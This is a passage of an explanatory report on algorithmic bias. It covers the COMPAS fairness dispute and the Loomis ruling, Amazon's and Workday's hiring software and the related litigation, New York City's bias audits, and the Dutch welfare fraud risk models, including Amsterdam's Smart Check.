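ProPublica accepted that about 60% of the higher-risk predictions were right for both Black and white defendants, but replied that the wrong ones still disproportionately affected Black defendants. In a law review analysis of the dispute, Hamilton treats each side's choice of error measure as a strategy for arguing its case.

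Some critics said that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) repeated the comparison across the range of possible cut-offs and found unequal error rates throughout. She also doubted that a high cut-off suits the courts, citing estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

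Other complaints concerned the data. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concedes that four of the 10,985 defendants in one analysis had records with overlapping dates, too few to change the result. The reporters also checked 400 records and found that they had matched 3.75% of them wrongly. So few errors could not produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

Differences in age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher score, and still had 1.72 times the odds after Chouldechova adjusted for these factors. The rest of the gap may come from inputs that her analysis left out, but outsiders can't easily check this while the weights are secret.

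COMPAS scores for women and men did badly by Northpointe's own standard of fairness. In Broward County, 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who read the same score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

### Why the two measures conflict

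Chouldechova used the definitions of the measures to show that the racial gap in error rates was not an accident. Her derivation starts from a group of N people with base rate p, false negative rate FNR and positive predictive value PPV.

1. Np people reoffend and N(1 − p) do not.
2. The tool correctly flags every reoffender it does not miss, so the number of true positives is TP = Np × (1 − FNR).
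3. By definition, PPV = TP / (TP + FP). Solving for the false positives gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
4. The false positive rate is FP divided by the number of people who do not reoffend. Substituting the expressions above gives:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. Two invented groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%, show how large the difference can be.

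| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged, if 70% of flags are right | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

The tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there, including more who will not reoffend. Because Group A also has fewer people who will not reoffend, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

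An operator could remove the gap only by giving up something else. To lower Group A's false positive rate to 12.9% while keeping the PPV at 70%, the tool would have to miss 70% of Group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. The operator could instead accept a false positive rate of 30% in both groups and keep the FNR unchanged. The tool would then wrongly flag 210 people in Group B, and only half of its flags in that group would be correct.

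Chouldechova calculated from the Broward data that if the score had the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, its false negative rate for Black defendants would rise to about 70%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the PPV differ between races, for example by using a different cut-off for each.

Different base rates explain only part of the gap in Broward County. COMPAS also missed a much larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. If it had missed only 28% of white reoffenders, with the same PPV, then by the formula the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%, and the gap would have been 13 points instead of 21. Although the formula rules out equality on every measure at once, it does not require a gap as large as the one ProPublica found.

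Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that estimate probabilities, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.6, 60% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
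- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A risk score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Suppose reoffenders average a score of x in both groups and everyone else averages y. If a fraction p of a group reoffends, the group's average score is px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires this to equal p. Rearranging gives y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction, where every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so x = 1 and y = 0.

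Even meeting the conditions approximately requires the groups to have nearly equal base rates or the predictions to be nearly perfect. Face recognition can come close to perfect prediction, as the Idemia test showed, but predicting crime is much harder. In pairs of Broward defendants where one reoffended sooner than the other, COMPAS ranked the two correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

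### What arrest records leave out

All these calculations use arrests to measure reoffending, but the police never identify many offenders and sometimes arrest innocent people. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

Arrest records can distort comparisons between groups if the police catch offenders from one group more often. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each group reoffend, but the police arrest all 500 in Group A and only 300 in Group B. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 30%, even though the true rates were equal. A score calibrated to arrests would understate the risk in Group B, and an evaluator would count 200 people who reoffended as not having done so.

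Arrest records alone cannot show whether the true base rates in Broward County were closer together than 51% and 39% or further apart. This weakens both sides' evidence, because Northpointe's predictive parity and ProPublica's error rates rely on the same records. More arrest data would not help, because it would have the same gaps.

### Which measure tracks unfairness

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately did not recommend which condition to give up. The choice depends on what makes a risk score unfair.

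The argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and 40% for another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Calibration is therefore a sensible minimum, but it is easy to satisfy. If 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B reoffended, a tool that gave each person their group's rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated, even though it ignored everything else about them.

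The argument for error-rate balance is that if people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, they have done nothing to deserve them. Chouldechova connects this to punishment by supposing that a court gives a long sentence to everyone with a high score and a short one to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap in average sentence between the groups is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the invented example, if a high score adds a year, people in Group A who would not have reoffended serve about two months more on average than those in Group B. When she applied hypothetical rules modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines to the Broward data, Black defendants received longer average sentences whether or not they reoffended, except on the most serious charges, for which there were few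 cases.

A good objection to this argument is that a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If the police arrested another 500 people from Group A for trivial offences, and the tool correctly gave them all low scores, the group's false positive rate would fall from 30% to 15%, even though the tool would treat the original 1,000 people exactly as before. Unequal error rates therefore can't prove that the tool treats similar people differently, though they do show which group its mistakes harm more.

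How much that matters depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova limits her argument to cases where a high score leads to a penalty. Some agencies use scores to decide who gets treatment or support. A false positive may then mean only unneeded help, while a false negative leaves someone without help they need. In pretrial detention, a false positive can keep someone in jail, so error rates deserve at least as much attention as calibration.

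Both positions rest on the assumption that courts may treat people according to their predicted behaviour. A third position is that courts should not do this in sentencing, because punishment should depend on what a person did and not on what similar people later do. On this view, even a perfectly calibrated score with equal error rates would be a bad reason for a longer sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted part of this view in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

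### The Loomis ruling

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge cited the risk assessment, along with Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime, in ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

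Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process because he could not check its secret formula, his scores were based on group data, and the formula took his sex into account. In July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica's story, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could verify the answers about his record and dispute the resulting scores, that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate.

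The first of these reasons is weak, because a defendant can confirm that the software has the right number of arrests without knowing whether it gives them too much weight. An expert witness for Loomis had testified that judges did not know which population COMPAS compared a defendant with.

The court did restrict how judges use the scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

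- The company has kept the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet completed a study to check its accuracy on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

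These warnings may make judges more careful, but they do not change the scores. The limits are also hard to enforce. A judge may still consider a high score when deciding whether probation is safe, and a person who does not get probation may go to prison. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this, although the judge had named the risk assessment as a reason at sentencing.

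### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

Northpointe contested the charge of bias, and courts continued to use COMPAS. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the Loomis ruling as support for using the tool in sentencing. Severson describes COMPAS as one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, used by hundreds of jurisdictions, and notes that its weights remain secret. In Wisconsin, it informs decisions from arrest to discharge, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS*. The department's report for fiscal 2025 describes staff using it from intake onwards, with the results affecting which programmes people enter and how officers supervise them (Wisconsin Department of Corrections).

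Some operators use COMPAS to predict something other than crime. Staff at the Bernalillo County jail in New Mexico run it within 72 hours of admission to predict whether a prisoner will break jail rules, which helps them choose the prisoner's security level. They overrode the recommendation in about 4.8% of cases. Severson's evaluation covers 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024. It sets out to compare results by age and sex, but not by race, the comparison that started the dispute in Florida.

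Other states are reconsidering which tools to use. The Nebraska Department of Correctional Services (2025) examined whether its agencies should replace their mixture of risk tools with a single one, either an existing product or a new one built for the state's population. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) advises state prisons that are considering AI classification tools to examine the purpose, the people affected, the data and their own capacity for oversight. It neither endorses nor rejects any product.

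Michigan has a new system for scoring prisoners, which reportedly predicts violence in prison about 30% better. Knutsson (2026), in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, reports that Recidiviz, a technology non-profit, denies that the system uses AI to classify prisoners, because it follows fixed rules. That distinction may matter to the public, but fixed rules are still subject to the conflict between fairness measures, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any way of assigning risk scores, even an official's judgement without software.

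## Hiring software at Amazon and Workday

Hiring software can rank thousands of job applications in minutes, and a recruiter may never see those it ranks low. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that favoured men. Workday, which sells hiring software to thousands of employers, is fighting a lawsuit alleging that its tools are biased.

### How Amazon's tool came to favour men

Amazon began building programs to review résumés in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. Dastin (2018) revealed the project in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people familiar with it. The software gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One of the five sources said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

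The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

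A mostly male set of résumés does not fully explain why the model penalised the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied in the past, and 20 of the women had used the word. If Amazon had hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women, penalising the word would not help a model predict who was hired. If Amazon had hired only 5% of the women, the word would be associated with a lower chance of being hired, and a model trained to predict hiring would penalise it. A model trained to find résumés that resemble past ones could penalise the word even if Amazon had hired men and women at the same rate, because only 2% of résumés contained it.

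Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems, so it is unclear which of these happened. Goodman favours the last explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. She argues that a tool looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but the people who spoke to Reuters said the software could still discriminate in other ways. The software also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code. These verbs are proxy variables for an applicant's sex. Each is a weak clue, but a model with 50,000 terms can combine many of them.

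A developer can test for leftover proxies by training a second model to predict applicants' sex from the remaining terms. If its predictions are accurate, the scoring model still has the information it needs to discriminate. Deleting every term that helps the prediction isn't a good solution, because some of those terms also describe relevant experience.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, more than a year before the public heard about the tool. The company kept a much weaker version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. One of Dastin's sources said a new team was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

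It is also unclear how much harm the tool did. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Reuters did not identify anyone who lost a job because of it. The case is good evidence of how a model can pick up proxies, but it does little to show that the tool harmed applicants.

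### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer refuses to interview women. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that seems neutral disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it. Amazon's team presumably didn't intend to penalise women, so a claim against such a tool would normally be for disparate impact.

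Federal guidelines from 1978 give a rule of thumb for spotting it. Under the four-fifths rule, a practice deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. In this invented example, software decides which applicants get an interview:

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Women | 100 | 20 | 20% |

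The women's rate is 67% (20/30) of the men's, so the software fails. It would have to select at least 24 women to pass.

The ratio can mislead in both small and large groups. If the software chose 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio would be the same, but the difference could easily be chance. If it chose 50% of 100,000 men and 42% of 100,000 women, the ratio would be 84%, and the software would pass even though 8,000 fewer women got interviews. Courts therefore also consider statistical tests.

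Like demographic parity, the four-fifths rule does not account for who was qualified. Qualifications matter later, when an employer can defend a practice that excludes more women by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The test for age is easier to meet, since the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### Whether a software vendor can be liable

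Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. For another job, the rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

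Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that anti-discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it.

Lin let the main claims proceed in July 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had given it part of a traditional employer's job, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin reasoned that if this was true, Workday was their agent, even though software did the work.

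Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product was not involved in the decision. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling its customers. The lawyer conceded that employers who did not know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination, which would leave nobody liable unless the vendor could be.

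The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC argued among other things that Workday functions as an employment agency. Lin rejected that theory because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and Workday had not recruited him. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because even if Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, that would not prove it intended them.

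To prove disparate impact, a plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity. At this early stage, Mobley only had to make these points plausible. Lin thought that more than 100 rejections across many industries, some in the middle of the night, were enough. The rejections are much weaker as proof, because an employer can use simple rules, such as a required licence, to reject people automatically at any hour without AI.

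The federal government has since become less likely to bring such cases. The EEOC later deleted the AI guidance it had cited in support of Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expects the federal government to bring few or no new disparate impact cases, but state agencies and private plaintiffs to bring more.

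### The age collective and the California claims

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, in which people must choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A person belongs to the group if three things are true:

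- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills listed in a job advert with those in an application. It rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or reports that it can't give a score. An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. Lin left the two sides to work out whether "good" or "fair" should count too.

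Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that the size of an alleged wrong is no reason to keep its possible victims from hearing about it. She also held that members need not show they were qualified, at least to seek an order to stop the practice, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms.

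Her decision was preliminary and did not find that the software is biased. At this stage the judge asks only whether the plaintiffs have plausibly alleged a common policy. After the two sides exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the court to break up the group, and the judge then examines the evidence more strictly.

In July 2025 Lin expanded the case to include applicants scored by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three more plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination, and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act.

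Workday asked the court to dismiss the California claims because some plaintiffs live outside California. Judge Lin refused on 22 June 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she relied on allegations that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that under California law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

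Lin also let Jill Hughes, one of the new plaintiffs, pursue a disability claim based on proxies. According to HR Dive, Hughes alleges discrimination over asthma and her history of cancer. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint that hiring software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. If so, a gap in a résumé could serve as a proxy for illness, as the word "women's" did for sex in Amazon's tool. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not received permission to add it.

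The California claims could become important if the federal age claim fails on a point of law. Citing decisions from two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country, Workday argues that the federal age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court later sides with Workday, the federal age collective could fail even if the software is biased.

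### Workday's attempt to split up the plaintiffs

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the plaintiffs accuse Workday of training its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday denies this.

Workday responded with two court filings on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. One opposes the proposed classes, and the other asks Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them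 on and how to configure them. It also argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

This last argument is serious, because anyone the AI did not score falls outside Lin's definition of the group. But the plaintiffs depend on Workday and its customers for the records. In 2025 Workday confirmed that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with those customers' consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. The records should therefore show who belongs to the group, at least for that feature.

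Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that Lin drew in 2024 from Mobley's rejections, but it doesn't rule out discrimination by the software, because most applications fail whether or not a feature is enabled. Employers made about 27 million offers from 356 million applications in 2024, or one for every 13, according to figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. Even if a tool halved older applicants' chances, most people would still report rejection or silence from both sets of employers. A useful comparison would need success rates by age for each set.

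Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. It also says the expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work histories could be used in place of age to identify members of the group. Such proxies can also help an evaluator detect discrimination.

The two sides also disagree about whether to combine results from different employers. Workday says that its responsibility can be judged only job by job. An invented example with two employers shows why combining them can mislead:

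| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Employer Y | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Combined | 210 of 500 (42%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

Each employer treats men and women equally, but the combined figures fail the four-fifths rule badly because more women applied to the employer that interviews a smaller share of its applicants. A group case is still possible, because a statistician can compare applicants for the same job and then add up the differences across many jobs. Lin said in 2025 that a common policy can have a net effect even if some units show none, but Workday can now try to prove that its features are not a common policy.

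A controlled experiment would give better evidence of cause. An evaluator could submit the same application twice, changing only the graduation year from 1995 to 2015, and compare the ratings. Researchers have used this method on employers and chatbots, but someone would have to apply it to Workday's own features. The test would not show how much weight recruiters give to the ratings.

Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its technology looks only at job qualifications, and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the test data, but a magistrate judge refused in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Privilege may encourage companies to look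 for bias, since they need not fear having to give the results to an opponent, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what Workday's tests found.

Lin will hear both disputes on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the age collective, its members would have to sue individually, which few people are likely to do over a rejected job application.

### New York City's bias audits

A lawsuit can take years and starts only after people believe they have been harmed. New York City tried to catch bias earlier with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares groups' selection rates, or their rates of above-average scores, as the four-fifths rule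 does.

The law has large gaps. It sets no ratio that a tool must reach, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, which are central to the case against Workday. The law also applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers initially decide whether theirs does. An employer that accepts Workday's view that customers keep full control of hiring might conclude that it has nothing to publish.

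Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But Mills also cites a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller that found the city's enforcement inadequate. Fines do little to deter employers who don't expect to be caught, and applicants can't be relied on to report violations. Critics of hiring software told Reuters in 2018 that candidates might never know an employer was using it. If an employer ignores its duty to tell them, they are unlikely to complain that it also skipped the required audit.

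Mills reports that Connecticut has, since 1 October 2026, barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An applicant must still find evidence of discrimination, which the employer may not have the data to provide.

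## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits to working parents, introduced a risk model to catch incorrect and fraudulent claims early. Over the following years, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay money they no longer had. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By then the city of Amsterdam was building a different system, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found, but abandoned it after a live trial in 2023.

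### The childcare benefits scandal

The tax authority's model scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and non-Dutch applicants received higher scores, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), which describes research by Amnesty International. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that the authority treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. The model used nationality directly, whereas Amazon's hiring tool had picked up an applicant's sex through proxies.

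Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without anyone reprogramming it. Such a model can reinforce its own mistakes, because officials who check more claims by foreigners will find more errors in those claims.

Claims with high scores went to an official, who had to review them without knowing why the model had rated them as risky. The score did not itself stop payments, but officials could suspend them and ask for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. The authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare bill had no right to any benefit for that year. They had to repay all of it, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused a normal repayment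 plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

The model was therefore only one cause of the harm. Even Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls it a small but important part of the scandal. Officials also chose targets without it, for example by investigating a childcare agency and stopping the benefits of all its clients. If parents had only had to repay the disputed amount, most families would have faced some paperwork and perhaps a modest bill after a false positive. If the model had ignored nationality but the repayment rule had stayed the same, the authority would still have ruined families, though probably fewer from minorities.

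There is no reliable count of the victims. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, says the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal* (2026), these parents qualified because the authority had supposedly stopped their benefit without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Government auditors later confirmed that records of such letters exist and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

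The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, at most about 24,000 of the people compensated were victims. None of these figures shows how many families were harmed by the model and how many by officials who acted without it.

Many families suffered more than debt. Some parents divorced, and some lost custody of their children. In November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

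### Fines and slow compensation

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using applicants' nationality, including in the risk model. It fined the tax authority another €3.7 million in 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines went from one part of the state to another, and none of the money went to the families.

The government had promised in 2020 to compensate the victims, and each recognised victim gets at least €30,000. More than 69,000 people applied, and officials finished assessing their claims at the end of 2025, according to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum, and the average payment was about €40,400. The total had passed €1.7 billion by then, according to official answers published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026).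 If 20,000 recipients were not entitled to the money, at least €600 million went to the wrong people. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not reclaim it. NRC also found that officials and politicians had not heeded warnings about these payments, which delayed help for real victims.

Some victims lost more than the standard payment covers. The government wants to make each of them an offer by the end of 2027, by which time compensation will have taken longer than the six years of false accusations. In September 2026, the foundation that handles many of these claims was completing only about 300 a month. It needs to complete at least 675 a month, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

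### How Smart Check scored applicants

Amsterdam once used a scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors for welfare fraud. Rotterdam's algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, and the city suspended it after journalists found it biased against women, parents and others.

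In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home without warning. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people for investigation and find errors in a larger share of their cases. The city projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

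Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs. In its basic form, such a model calculates a risk score p as follows:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each x is an input, and each f is a curve that the training algorithm fits to past cases. Because the model adds up the curves' values, an official can see how much each input raised or lowered a person's score. The inputs included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postcodes. Applicants who scored above 0.56 were investigated further.

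The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### The fairness measure Amsterdam chose

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It therefore chose to equalise the false positive share, FP divided by everyone in the group, because a needless investigation can do real harm. The false positive rate divides the same number by only those group members who should not have been flagged. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of Smart Check show how much the choice matters:

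| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, by about 30% on the city's measure and by 70% on the false positive rate. The last row shows the reverse, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong than flags on non-Dutch applicants.

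The first two gaps differ because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that does not merit investigation. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation. The city's measure therefore made the bias look smaller. It suited the aim of spreading the burden, but the false positive rate matters more to an applicant who has made no mistake.

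### Bias in the first version and the attempt to correct it

Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The model's inputs did not include nationality or sex, so some inputs presumably acted as proxies for them.

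The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few operators do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model's first version was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. An invented example with 200 cases shows how the method works:

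| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Each weight is the number of cases expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. During training, a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts as 1.25 mistakes. After weighting, half of each group is worth investigating, so the model gains little from using an input as a proxy for nationality.

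In the city's tests, the correction made the false positive share almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

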